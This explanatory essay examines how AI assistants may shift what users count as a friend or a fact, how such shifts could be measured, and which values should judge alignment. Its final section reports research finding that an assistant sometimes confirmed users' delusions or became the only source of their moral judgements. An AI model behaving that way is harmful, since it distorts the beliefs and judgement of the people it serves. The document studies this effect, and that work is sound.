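# How AI Assistants Change Their Users' Categories, and Which Values Should Judge the Result

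## Why a changed category matters for alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act in line with what people want or value. Much of this work now concerns assistants, meaning deployed conversational AI systems, whether general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or products sold as companions. Judging whether an assistant is aligned requires comparing what it does with what its users value, and users express their values in ordinary categories. They want to know the facts, spend time with friends and do creative work. If months with the assistant change what a user counts as a fact, a friend or a creative work, the comparison has two possible results, one by her old categories and one by her new ones.

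Many people could be affected. OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. The company's later figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users may count some people twice, because OpenAI's researchers have counted accounts and browser cookies, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains. A Pew Research Center survey, which avoids this double counting, found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

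### What a category is

A category is a concept that a person uses to sort cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts also play a role in inference, memory, learning and decision-making, but there is still dispute about what concepts are.

Psychologists at first thought of a concept as a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. This works well for "triangle" but badly for "friend". Eleanor Rosch, who took the idea from Wittgenstein, proposed that people sort things by prototypes, sets of properties that members typically have. A penguin can't fly, as birds typically do, but it has enough of the other properties to count as a bird, if an odd one. People are slower and less accurate at categorizing atypical members, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes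 these typicality effects as robust. A common refinement gives each feature a weight, so typical members have more of the heavily weighted features. According to the textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation*, borderline items share features with several categories or aren't close to any.

On this picture, a category has a boundary, typical examples that come to mind first, and features that count towards membership. For "friend", the features might include knowing you well, keeping your confidences, visiting you in hospital and sometimes needing your help. An old schoolmate is a typical example, and a colleague you eat lunch with is a borderline one. An assistant has an unusual mix of features. It is available at any hour and may remember what you told it months ago, but it will never need your help.

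A formula helps to keep the parts separate. Let m(x) be the degree to which a person counts x as a friend:

m(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

Each f is 1 if she believes x has the feature and 0 if she believes it does not. The weights w add up to 1, and the boundary t is the degree at which she begins to answer yes. A category shift is a change in the boundary, the typical examples or the feature weights. A new belief about one case changes only the value of an f.

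The formula is a simplification, and other theories of concepts would describe a shift differently. If concepts are definitions, a shift adds or drops a condition. If people store examples and compare new cases with them, a daily hour with an assistant might shift a category by adding examples. Under all of these theories, a person can sort a case differently without learning anything new about it.

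### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a user spent her evenings with people last year, but now spends them with a companion app and calls it a friend. At least four different things could have happened to her.

| Change | What happened | Where it enters | What one would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new belief about one case | She learned that the app now remembers past conversations, and remembering always counted towards friendship for her | an f for the app | She sorts everyone else as before |
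| A moved boundary | She believes the same about the app as last year, but no longer expects a friend ever to need her | a weight w, or t | Other one-sided relationships, say with a paid coach, come closer to counting |
| A changed preference | She sorts as before but cares less about friendship | how much she values friends' company | She gives up friends for other things too |
| A changed use of a word | She says "friend" as people say it of contacts on a social network | the label only | When she needs someone to hold a spare key, she thinks only of people |

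A new belief about an app and a moved boundary of the category "friend" are the two changes most likely to be confused, because either can lead a user to say sincerely, "it is my friend". We can tell them apart only by looking at how she classifies other cases. A new belief about the app changes only how she classifies the app. If she now thinks that a friend doesn't have to need her, that standard should also affect which people she counts as friends, including people she has never discussed with a machine. Both changes can also happen together. For example, a user who learns how much the app remembers may begin to think that remembering was always the main part of friendship.

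People's wording can also change when their categories have not. On a survey with the question "Do you have an AI friend?", a woman whose category of friend has changed and one who has only picked up the phrase would both answer yes. Loose usage may change the category over the years, so a change in wording is worth noticing, but on its own it is weak evidence that anyone reasons differently.

### Turing's prediction

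The idea that machines could change a concept is as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question of whether machines can think. He declined to answer it by looking at how the words are normally used, because that would leave the answer to a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to say which is which.

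Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that a person could talk of thinking machines without being contradicted.

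Turing's forecast about the game concerns how machines will do on a fixed test, while his forecast about words and opinion concerns people and combines several of the changes in the table. Educated opinion might change because machines came to meet the old standard for thinking, which would be a new belief about a case, or because the standard had loosened, which would be a category shift. Or people might change only how they talk. Turing did not say which he expected or name the cause, although it is hard to see what other than the machines could have produced the change. He offered the forecast as a conjecture, and it is weak evidence that machines do change concepts. But he recognized early that whether people contradict a claim depends on who they are and when they are speaking.

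Turing dismissed a Gallup poll as a way to settle what "think" means, but a poll would be the obvious way to check his forecast. A poll can establish how people sort cases in a given year, but not that they sort them correctly or that last year's respondents were wrong. A satisfaction survey of an assistant's current users has the same limits.

### Values before and after use

An alignment target is the set of values or preferences by which people train or judge a system. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen et al., 2024) lists intentions, preferences, instructions and values as possible targets, and chooses values. The differences between these matter for other purposes, but a change in a user's categories can change what meets any of them. For example, "Help me keep up with my friends" is an instruction, and what would satisfy it depends on whom the user counts as a friend.

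The target for any one user can come from two times. Her pre-deployment values are what she values, and the categories in which she expresses it, before she uses the assistant. Her post-deployment values are her values and categories after she has used it. "Deployment" here means her own first use, not the product's release. A teenager who has talked to assistants since primary school may have no meaningful "before", at least for some categories.

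*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates values, goals and preferences into three levels. Values are guiding principles that hold across situations, goals are what someone pursues in a particular situation to serve those values, and preferences rank the options. For example, friendship is a value, seeing friends this week is a goal, and choosing one assistant over another expresses a preference. The category "friend" connects the levels because it determines which evenings would count as seeing friends. If that category changes, a person's preferences can reverse even though they still hold the same value.

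Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire to measure how far people think a system understands and acts on what matters to them. They define this judgement as one people form after interacting with the system and observing it. The timing hardly matters for a short task, but after someone has used an assistant every day for a year, the questionnaire measures alignment with their post-deployment values, whether or not anyone chose that target.

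### An invented example

Before she has any AI assistant, a user says that she values time with friends, and she says so with the same conviction a year later. She could use either of two assistants. With Assistant A, she spends 6 hours a week with people and 8 with the AI. With Assistant B, she spends 8 hours a week with people and 1 with the AI. These numbers are made up.

If time with the AI does not count as time with a friend, B wins by 8 hours to 6. If it counts half, A wins, because it provides 6 + 4 = 10 hours and B provides 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. Her stated value and the hours are the same in both calculations.

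A surprisingly small change in how she counts time with the AI reverses the result, even if she doesn't come to see it as a friend like any other. If she counts an hour with the AI as a fraction m of an hour with a friend, A scores 6 + 8m and B scores 8 + m. A overtakes B once m exceeds 2/7, or just over 17 minutes per hour.

How much she cares about friendship doesn't affect which total is larger, because valuing each hour at v multiplies both totals by v. A researcher who asked her every month to rate the importance of time with friends from 1 to 10 could get a 9 each time and miss the change.

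Now suppose that the heavy use itself changes m. Eight hours a week with A raises it from 0 to a half, while one hour a week with B leaves it at 0. If asked at the end of the year, users of A will say that A serves their friendships better, users of B will say the same of B, and both groups will be right by their own count. A company that tests its product by asking its users would get a good result whichever of the two it had built.

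Asking the user how many hours she wants with people and how many with the AI would remove the ambiguity in "friends", but only once somebody has noticed that this distinction matters. People state their values before they know which distinctions they will need, and hardly anyone in 2015 would have thought to say "human friends". The answer about hours may also depend on when she is asked. She may give one split in January and another in December, partly because what she counts as company has changed, and better wording doesn't settle which answer should count.

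The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the user's earlier or later meaning of "friend". People have widened the word before, to include correspondents they never met, and few would call that a mistake. The user has also now experienced what she could only imagine earlier. But that experience came from the product being judged, which may have biased her view of it.

Whether real users' categories move, and how far, has to be measured. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* (January to December 2026) is using a randomised trial over several months to study whether prolonged use of language models changes how people perceive and evaluate other people, which is a closely related question.

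### What alignment research means by "values"

The alignment literature mostly lacks a settled view on which values it means, and from what point in time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 53% treat values as static.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues had two readers annotate each paper. The readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value and about 86% on whether it works with preferences or principles. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as static or dynamic, which is not much better than chance after correcting for accidental agreement, so the 53% figure is a rough impression. The sample is also skewed toward the tradition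 of training models on human feedback. The team started from four much-cited papers in that tradition and drew the rest from papers that cite them. Preferences predictably dominate such a sample, so the 82% figure describes that tradition better than alignment research as a whole.

The tradition is still influential, but its usual data cannot separate the changes in the table above. Typically, raters see two responses and pick the better one, and developers train the model towards the picks. Suppose that raters who use assistants heavily begin to pick warmer, more companionable replies. They may have learned something about what assistants can do, changed what they count as a friend, or come to care less about human company. The picks look the same in each case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people construct preferences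 out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can be evidence of those things but are a poor target in themselves. People also use their categories to construct preferences, so a preference can change because a category did.

A smaller line of work does put concepts first. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that what a person values, and is even capable of valuing, depends on the concepts she currently uses. It shows that in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what someone wants from what she does, a machine that ignores her concepts will get her values systematically wrong. An experiment in the paper also found that people reason about a person's concepts when they watch her act intentionally. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that humans and AI systems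 need shared concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

The remedy there is to match the machine's concepts more closely to the human's, but the human's concepts can drift even when the two match. An assistant's concept of a friend could match its user's perfectly in January and again in December, even if the assistant had changed the user's concept in between.

The closest earlier formal work on this problem concerns only machines. An artificial agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, its model of what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that if the agent replaces its ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and that the agent must resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goals. A person can go on planning after her categories shift. She can still plan her week around "time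 with friends" even if the phrase now refers to different evenings than it did a year ago, so nothing forces her, or anyone judging her assistant, to notice the change.

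## Measuring whether a category has moved and whether the assistant moved it

A user may not notice that her category of friend has shifted, so asking her is not much use. A researcher has to compare how she sorts cases at two times and then work out whether the assistant caused the difference. Finding the cause is usually harder, because people's categories also change when they grow older, move to another city or follow the news.

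### Choosing an instrument

The most direct test of whether a category has moved is a sorting task. The researcher writes short descriptions of relationships, a few clearly friendships, a few clearly not and most somewhere in between, and asks about each one, "Is this a friend?" Months later the same people sort the same descriptions again. Most of the descriptions should be about invented people, because users can't have learned anything new about them in the meantime. If users instead rate their own assistant on a single scale from "tool" to "friend", a changed rating could reflect something they learned about the assistant.

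Other instruments pick up changes that sorting misses.

| Instrument | What happens | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting borderline cases | People answer yes or no to fixed descriptions | A moved boundary | Why it moved, and any change among the clear cases |
| Typicality ratings | People rate how good an example each case is | New typical examples, even if every yes and no stays the same | Where the boundary lies |
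| Paired choices | People say which of two cases is more of a friend | Changed feature weights | A boundary that moves while the order of the cases stays the same |
| Similarity judgements | People say which two of three cases are most alike | A regrouping of cases that nobody thought to ask about | Whether the regrouping affects what people call a friend |
| Word use in dated texts | Researchers compare texts from different years | Changes across whole populations, including years before any study began | Who changed, and whether they sort cases differently |

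Paired choices need some arithmetic. Suppose person A remembers everything you tell her but never needs your help, while person B forgets most of it but does need you. If p is the share of respondents who say that A is more of a friend, a standard choice model sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = w(remembers) − w(needs you)

A rise in p from 40% to 60% moves the left-hand side from about −0.41 to +0.41, so remembering has gained weight relative to being needed. Only the relative sizes of the weights mean much, because respondents who merely answer more carefully the second time will raise all the estimated weights in proportion.

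Sorting and paired choices work well together because sorting locates the category's boundary and paired choices help explain why it moved. Data on word use in texts is easy to collect and goes back furthest, but it is the least direct evidence of what any particular user thinks.

### When the same answer means something else

All the questionnaire methods depend on people understanding the questions and the scale in the same way both times. When they don't, researchers call it a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study in education by George Howard and colleagues. After a programme meant to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard attributed this to a change in their standard for what counts as dogmatic.

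In research on organisations, Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues distinguished three types of change in 1976. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines them. Alpha change is real change, measured while both the scale and people's understanding of what it measures stay the same. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale, so the same behaviour gets a 2 the first time and a 3 the second. In gamma change, people redefine what they are rating.

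Suppose a user rates how close she is to her friends from 1 to 5, and her rating rises from 3 to 4. She may have grown closer to them (alpha). She may be as close as before but need less closeness to give a 4 (beta). Or she may now understand friendship as being listened to, so that she is answering a different question (gamma).

Most researchers want to measure alpha change and treat beta and gamma change as contamination, but those are the changes that someone studying categories wants to find. The types don't exactly match the parts of a category. A changed feature weight is a mild form of gamma change, while a moved boundary is closer to beta change, because it alters how much is enough to count as a member.

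Bedeian and colleagues proposed a test for beta change that asks people twice both how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher then fits a line through each person's ideal ratings,

later ideal = a + b × earlier ideal

If a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, the person has probably used the scale in the same way both times. If b is 1 but a is not 0, every rating has moved by the same amount. The test assumes that an ideal cannot undergo alpha change, which is a poor assumption for users of an assistant, who may simply come to want less time with friends. The test would misclassify this changed preference as a change in the scale or the concept, and telling these apart is especially important here.

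Howard's remedy was the retrospective pre-test, or then-test. At the end of the study, people rate how they are now and re-rate how they were at the beginning. Suppose a user rated the closeness of her friendships at 4 out of 10 in January and 7 in December. In December she also re-rates January, this time at 6. By her December standard she has gained only 1 point, and the other 2 points of the apparent gain come from recalibration.

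This works only if she remembers January accurately. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) compared 11 methods in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* and found none that was best overall. The rival explanations they list for a then-test result include faulty recall, a wish to give the socially desirable answer, and people's own theories about how they must have changed. Someone who believes a companion app rescued her social life may remember January as lonelier than it was.

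Using the then-test also means choosing which values to judge the assistant by. The test measures the whole year by the user's December standard, which reflects their categories after deployment. That makes sense for a patient who has learned what severe pain is like, but it needs justification when the assistant being evaluated may have supplied the new standard.

Anchoring vignettes avoid the problem of memory. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) had people rate themselves and hypothetical individuals, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings show differences in how people use the scale, and the researcher can correct the self-ratings accordingly. In a study of categories, the vignette ratings are the main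 result. If someone rates "Dana's neighbour listens to her every evening but has never asked her for anything" 45 in January and 60 in December, the change comes from the rater, because the description is the same.

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale for the vignettes as they use it for themselves, and vignette equivalence means that they all picture the same situation. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on health vignettes, with 52,388 respondents in ten countries and 4,528 in an American survey. It found encouraging support for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence, both between countries and between socioeconomic groups. Users and non-users of assistants could also picture the same vignette differently. Readers of a vignette about "an AI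 that Dana talks to" may each picture the AI they know, which is another reason to rely mainly on vignettes about people.

### How exposure alone can move a boundary

An assistant may change what a user counts as a friend just by changing the mix of cases the user meets, without saying anything about friendship.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed this with coloured dots. In their first study, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, on a continuum from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end. This share then stayed at 50% for one group, while for the other it fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and, from trial 351 onwards, 6%. Students in the stable group judged the dots at the end as they had at the beginning, but those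 in the other group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The next four studies tried to remove or reverse the effect. Telling people in advance that blue dots would become rarer did not remove it, and neither did making the drop sudden. In a study with 91 participants, the researchers told some to answer consistently and offered some of these a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The effect remained in every condition, although the regression estimates suggest that the bonus weakened it. When blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, the category shrank.

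The last two studies used more complex concepts. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rarer, the students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. For half of them, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching.

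The results are clear, but they may not apply directly to friendship. The participants were all Harvard students, and each study took place in a single session. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss one possible explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its place among the items they have recently seen. When nearly all the dots are purple, a middling dot ranks among the bluest. If this theory fully explains the effect, the boundary may move back as soon as the original mix returns, and Albrecht and Spektor say it is still unclear whether the change lasts. They also cite studies in which the effect appeared for judgements of women's body size but not men's, so it may depend on what people have already learned about the category. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports an experiment in which people's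 concept of mental illness widened as expected when clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small.

Feedback can reverse the direction in which a category moves. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed 51 people who did the dot task both with and without being told after each trial whether they were right. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original studies, and fewer with it. The researchers' explanation is that people without feedback notice how rarely they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes now come from calling a dot blue when it isn't.

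People get no feedback on whether they have correctly judged someone to be a friend, so the studies without feedback seem the better guide. Suppose a user starts spending half of her evenings with an assistant instead of with people. If she doesn't see the assistant as a clear friend, clear friends now make up a smaller share of her company. If the effect carries over, her threshold for calling someone a friend should fall, and borderline cases such as a friendly barista or the assistant itself should begin to count. But if she already sees the assistant as a clear friend, clear friends have become more common for her, so the category should shrink and the barista should no longer count. A researcher should therefore look for movement in both directions.

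Answering a questionnaire might also move the category being measured, because it exposes respondents to a run of cases. If hardly any of the cases are clear friends, respondents might lower their boundary for what counts as a friend as they answer. Each group must therefore see the same mix of cases in the same order in every round, and the researcher shouldn't tell people whether their answers were right.

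### An invented example

A trial could randomly assign people to use an assistant for six months or to do without one. Before it starts, an independent panel would score several dozen descriptions of human relationships for friend-likeness, from 0 to 100, and these scores would stay fixed. Participants would sort the descriptions into "friend" and "not a friend" at the start and at the end, and the researcher would find each group's boundary, the score at which half of the respondents say "friend".

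| Group | Boundary at the start | Boundary at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Controls | 70 | 68 | −2 |

The net shift is −8 − (−2) = −6 points. The controls' change of −2 points estimates how far the boundary would have moved without the assistant, so only the remaining 6 points count as an induced shift.

To see what 6 points means in practice, suppose that the share of people who call a case with score s a friend follows an S-shaped curve around the boundary b:

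share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − b)/10))

A relationship that scores 65 might be one with a neighbour who always listens but never asks for anything. At the start, 38% of each group call the neighbour a friend. At the end, 57% of users do, compared with 43% of controls.

Suppose instead that the boundary stays at 70 in both groups, but users' average rating of the assistant itself, on the same scale, rises from 40 to 54. Users still sort all the human cases as they did before, so they have changed their minds about the assistant without changing their category of friend.

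A survey that asked only "Is your assistant a friend?" could not tell these results apart. On the same curve, the share of users who say yes would be:

| | Boundary stays at 70 | Boundary falls to 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's rating stays at 40 | 5% | 10% |
| Assistant's rating rises to 54 | 17% | 31% |

Any rise from 5% to, say, 15% could come from either cause or from some of each, and the sorted human cases settle which.

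A researcher should also calculate the boundary separately for one-sided and mutual relationships, because the 6-point fall could have two causes with quite different remedies. If people have become more generous with the word "friend", the boundary should fall by about the same amount for every kind of relationship. If they no longer expect a friend to need them, it should fall a long way for one-sided relationships and hardly at all for mutual ones. A fall of 12 points for one-sided relationships and 0 for mutual ones would still average 6 if the task included equal numbers of each.

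Some of the shift may also be only in how users apply the word "friend". That is likely if their answers to questions that don't mention friends, such as who would hold a spare key, don't change along with the category's boundary.

### Did the assistant cause it?

Comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who didn't would give only weak evidence about what the assistant caused. Lonely people, for example, may be more drawn to companion apps and may already have a looser idea of friendship. Random assignment addresses this problem because the two groups should then differ at the start only by chance. Researchers should also compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, including people who stopped using the assistant after a week, because those who keep using it for six months are likely to be the ones who liked it.

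About half of American adults now use chatbots, so it is getting difficult to arrange a control group without AI. Some people in the control group will use one anyway, which will usually make the measured effect too small. Comparing two assistants is easier, but it only measures how their effects differ. If both lower the boundary by 6 points, the difference is zero and the trial will seem to have found no effect.

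What the controls do with their time also matters, because an hour a day with an assistant is an hour away from something else, possibly from friends. A further group that spends the hour on another solitary activity, such as keeping a diary, would help to show whether the conversations moved the boundary or whether less human company was enough to move it. The shift would be induced in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding what to change about its product.

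If the shift grew steadily as use rose from 10 to 30 to 60 minutes a day, that would be good evidence of a causal effect if the researcher had assigned the minutes at random, but weak evidence if users had chosen them. The trial should also measure the boundary again some weeks after people stop using the assistant. If it has returned to 68, the effect may have been like the one with the dots, a temporary result of the recent mix of cases. If it is still at 62, the shift is more serious.

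Trials that can detect modest shifts are large. With two equal groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.2 this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group, or 784 in total. If individual boundaries in the example had a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 would be a shift of 3 points. The 6-point shift would be an effect of 0.4 and would need only 98 people per group. An effect of 0.1 would need nearly 1,570.

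If a fifth of participants drop out, the trial must recruit 490 per group to finish with 392. Measuring everyone's boundary at the start reduces the number needed. If the first and last measurements correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the 392 by about half, to roughly 200. Following 200 people per group for six months is still expensive, and a small trial that finds no shift has probably not ruled out one that would matter across a billion users.

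### Spillover

The calculation assumes that the assistant affects only its users. If users talk to the controls, some of the controls' 2-point change may also come from the assistant, which would make the 6-point estimate too low. To check, a researcher can assign whole friend groups or workplaces, give the assistant to only some members of the chosen groups, and compare the non-users there with people in groups where nobody has it. This takes even more participants, because people in the same group resemble each other. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the number needed rises by 30%, from 392 to about 510.

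*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports the two closest experiments so far, both randomised. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to write replies to five customer complaints. Each person was randomly given a version instructed either to be warm and empathic or to keep formally to company guidelines. Each then talked about the task face to face for around five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

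People who use the same assistant for the same task will share much of its vocabulary even if it doesn't influence them. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each spoken utterance with the words the speaker had seen and with the words a random person in the other condition had seen. Utterances shared an average of 3.00 words with what the speaker had seen and 2.79 with what the other person had seen (p = 0.0185). This is decent evidence that an assistant's style carries over into later conversation between people, but the effect is small. The paper describes it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the two averages imply about one extra word in every five utterances.

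The second study put 69 people into 20 teams, which spent 40 minutes on a puzzle by video call. During the call they heard pre-recorded messages from a voice presented as an AI "Puzzle Master". After the voice used its terms for the main parts of the puzzle, the teams' use of those terms rose by 6 percentage points compared with terms it had not just mentioned. This happened even though 77% of participants did not see the AI as a member of the team.

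Riedl and colleagues also report an effect on shared mental models, meaning the team's common understanding of the task. A change in that understanding would be closer to a category shift than a borrowed word is. The result is hard to rely on. They report F(3, 65) = 5.5 and p = 0.041, but that F gives a p-value of about 0.002, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The test also seems to treat participants as independent, although they worked in only 20 teams, five per condition.

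Neither study had a group without AI, and neither followed people beyond the session. Everyone whose speech the researchers analysed had heard or read the AI's words directly. The experiments show that an assistant's words can turn up in conversations between people, which is a plausible first step towards affecting non-users. They don't test whether a non-user adopts anything from the assistant, or whether anyone sorts cases differently afterwards.

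### Why word frequency is not meaning

Texts can show changes on a larger scale than any trial can. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) tracks words that a language model overuses. To identify them, Juzek split sentences from 2020 and 2021 news articles in half, had GPT-4.1-mini continue up to 100,000 first halves per language, and compared the results with the second halves that people had written. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. For each language, he then counted the 20 most overused content words in news text from before and after the release of ChatGPT.

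Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words that the model overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words that it uses about as often as people do became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 of the 34 languages. They rose by 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by a third in Persian. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduces the average rise to 9.9%.

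Assistants probably have something to do with this. But Juzek calls the finding correlational, and he could not control for yearly changes in the collection's mix of news sources. We also can't tell from the counts whether journalists have picked up the assistant's vocabulary themselves, which would be a change in people, or have only let the assistant write the article.

Even a perfect count would measure only how often people use a word, which can stay the same while the category changes. Suppose "friend" appears 100 times per million words in both 2020 and 2026, but in 2026 twenty of those uses refer to software. The word could also become twice as common without changing meaning, because newspapers are running more stories about loneliness. Counts of a phrase such as "creative AI" have the same weakness.

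Researchers study a word's meaning by looking at the words around it. In *DHPLT*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) published web texts in 41 languages from three periods, 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024 onwards, usually with a million documents per language and period. They also provide embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers based on its contexts so that words with similar uses end up close together, and lexical substitutes, which are the words a language model would put in a given word's place. As a check, they looked up the nearest neighbours of "AI", which came from video games in the earliest period, included chatbots and machine learning in the middle one, and included ChatGPT and generative AI in the latest.

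The same method could show whether "app" and "chatbot" have become neighbours of "friend". It would be most useful for finding categories worth testing on people. The dates are approximate because Fedorova and colleagues know when a crawler downloaded each page but not when someone wrote it, so a page from 2024 may contain text from 2001. A new neighbour for "friend" could also mean that companies now market more apps as friends. And assistants will have written some of the recent pages, so a change in how the word is used on the web may partly be a change in how assistants use it.

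## Evidence on what counts as a fact

People usually want more than a confident answer before they call a claim a fact. They may want a named source, the word of someone in a position to know, or a check they could repeat. A shift in the category "fact" would change how much each of these counts. Someone who once required a source or a check would come to treat a claim as established because an assistant said it.

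Most research on assistants and belief measures whether people come to accept a particular claim or opinion. Studies of people who ask chatbots to verify claims come closer to measuring what people count as a fact, but they don't follow anyone from before they first used an assistant.

### Telling a lower standard from a new belief

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets and treats its "yes" as settled, though a year ago she would have read the leaflet. The assistant may have convinced her of this one claim by explaining the chemistry well. Or she may have learned over the year that it is usually right about medicines. That would change her belief about the assistant but not her standard, which always let her rely on a well-informed source. Or her standard may have changed, so that she no longer requires anyone to have checked.

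A researcher could test this by telling her that the assistant consulted nothing before answering and is often wrong about drug interactions. She should go back to the leaflet if she was relying on the assistant's track record, but she will see no need to if she now accepts an assistant's word as enough.

Researchers could adapt the friendship sorting task to test this on many people. Participants would sort unfamiliar claims, each with a note on its support, such as a linked source, an expert's statement or an assistant's answer alone. If assistant users come to accept more of the unsupported answers than controls do, even from an assistant described as unreliable, their standard for what counts as a fact has probably changed.

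### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how an assistant could do part of a person's thinking about what to believe. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to save mental effort, such as storing passwords on a computer. Belief offloading means using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief.

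They set three conditions, which one of their examples illustrates. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an assistant where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The first condition, uptake, is that she comes to believe Waitrose is the place to shop at least partly because of the suggestion. The second, formation, is that she reasons from the belief or acts on it, here by shopping there. The third, integration, is that the belief persists and guides her in other situations. In the example, she comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose, although she might have chosen a cheaper store based on her own values.

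The definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues later allow that uptake and formation may be enough. If all three are required, no single-session experiment can show belief offloading.

They contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person asks the assistant to do the research but decides for herself. In offloading, she hands the assistant the content of a belief, its justification or the policy for updating it. Offloading only the content changes what she believes about a particular subject, such as supermarkets. Offloading the justification or the policy comes closer to changing her standard, and the change would show when she began to settle unrelated questions the same way. One offloaded belief can also affect many others. A user who lets an assistant tell her which news sources are reliable may form dozens of beliefs from those sources.

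Much of this also describes a patient who trusts her doctor. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but a doctor making a diagnosis also generates and frames a claim. Offloading a belief is therefore not a mistake in itself. The account is also purely conceptual. It leaves open whether repeated use leads people to treat AI-generated reasons as better evidence than their own experience or other people's testimony, which is the shift at issue here.

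### When users treat an answer as proof

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distorted beliefs and judgements in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They had Claude models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and summarised groups of similar ones. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

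The main measures concern risk. Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs. Severe cases, such as the assistant confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgements to the assistant. Severe cases of this, such as a user trusting only the assistant's ethical guidance, were rarer but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

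The researchers looked for signs within each conversation that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, and no inauthentic value judgements, meaning ones out of line with the user's own values. The second result is weak evidence that none occurred, because a user would have had to notice the problem and mention it before the conversation ended.

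A rate per conversation is also different from a rate per person. If the 0.048% were spread evenly across users, someone who had one conversation a day would have a 16% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. If a few people account for most of the cases, which seems more likely, far fewer users are affected.

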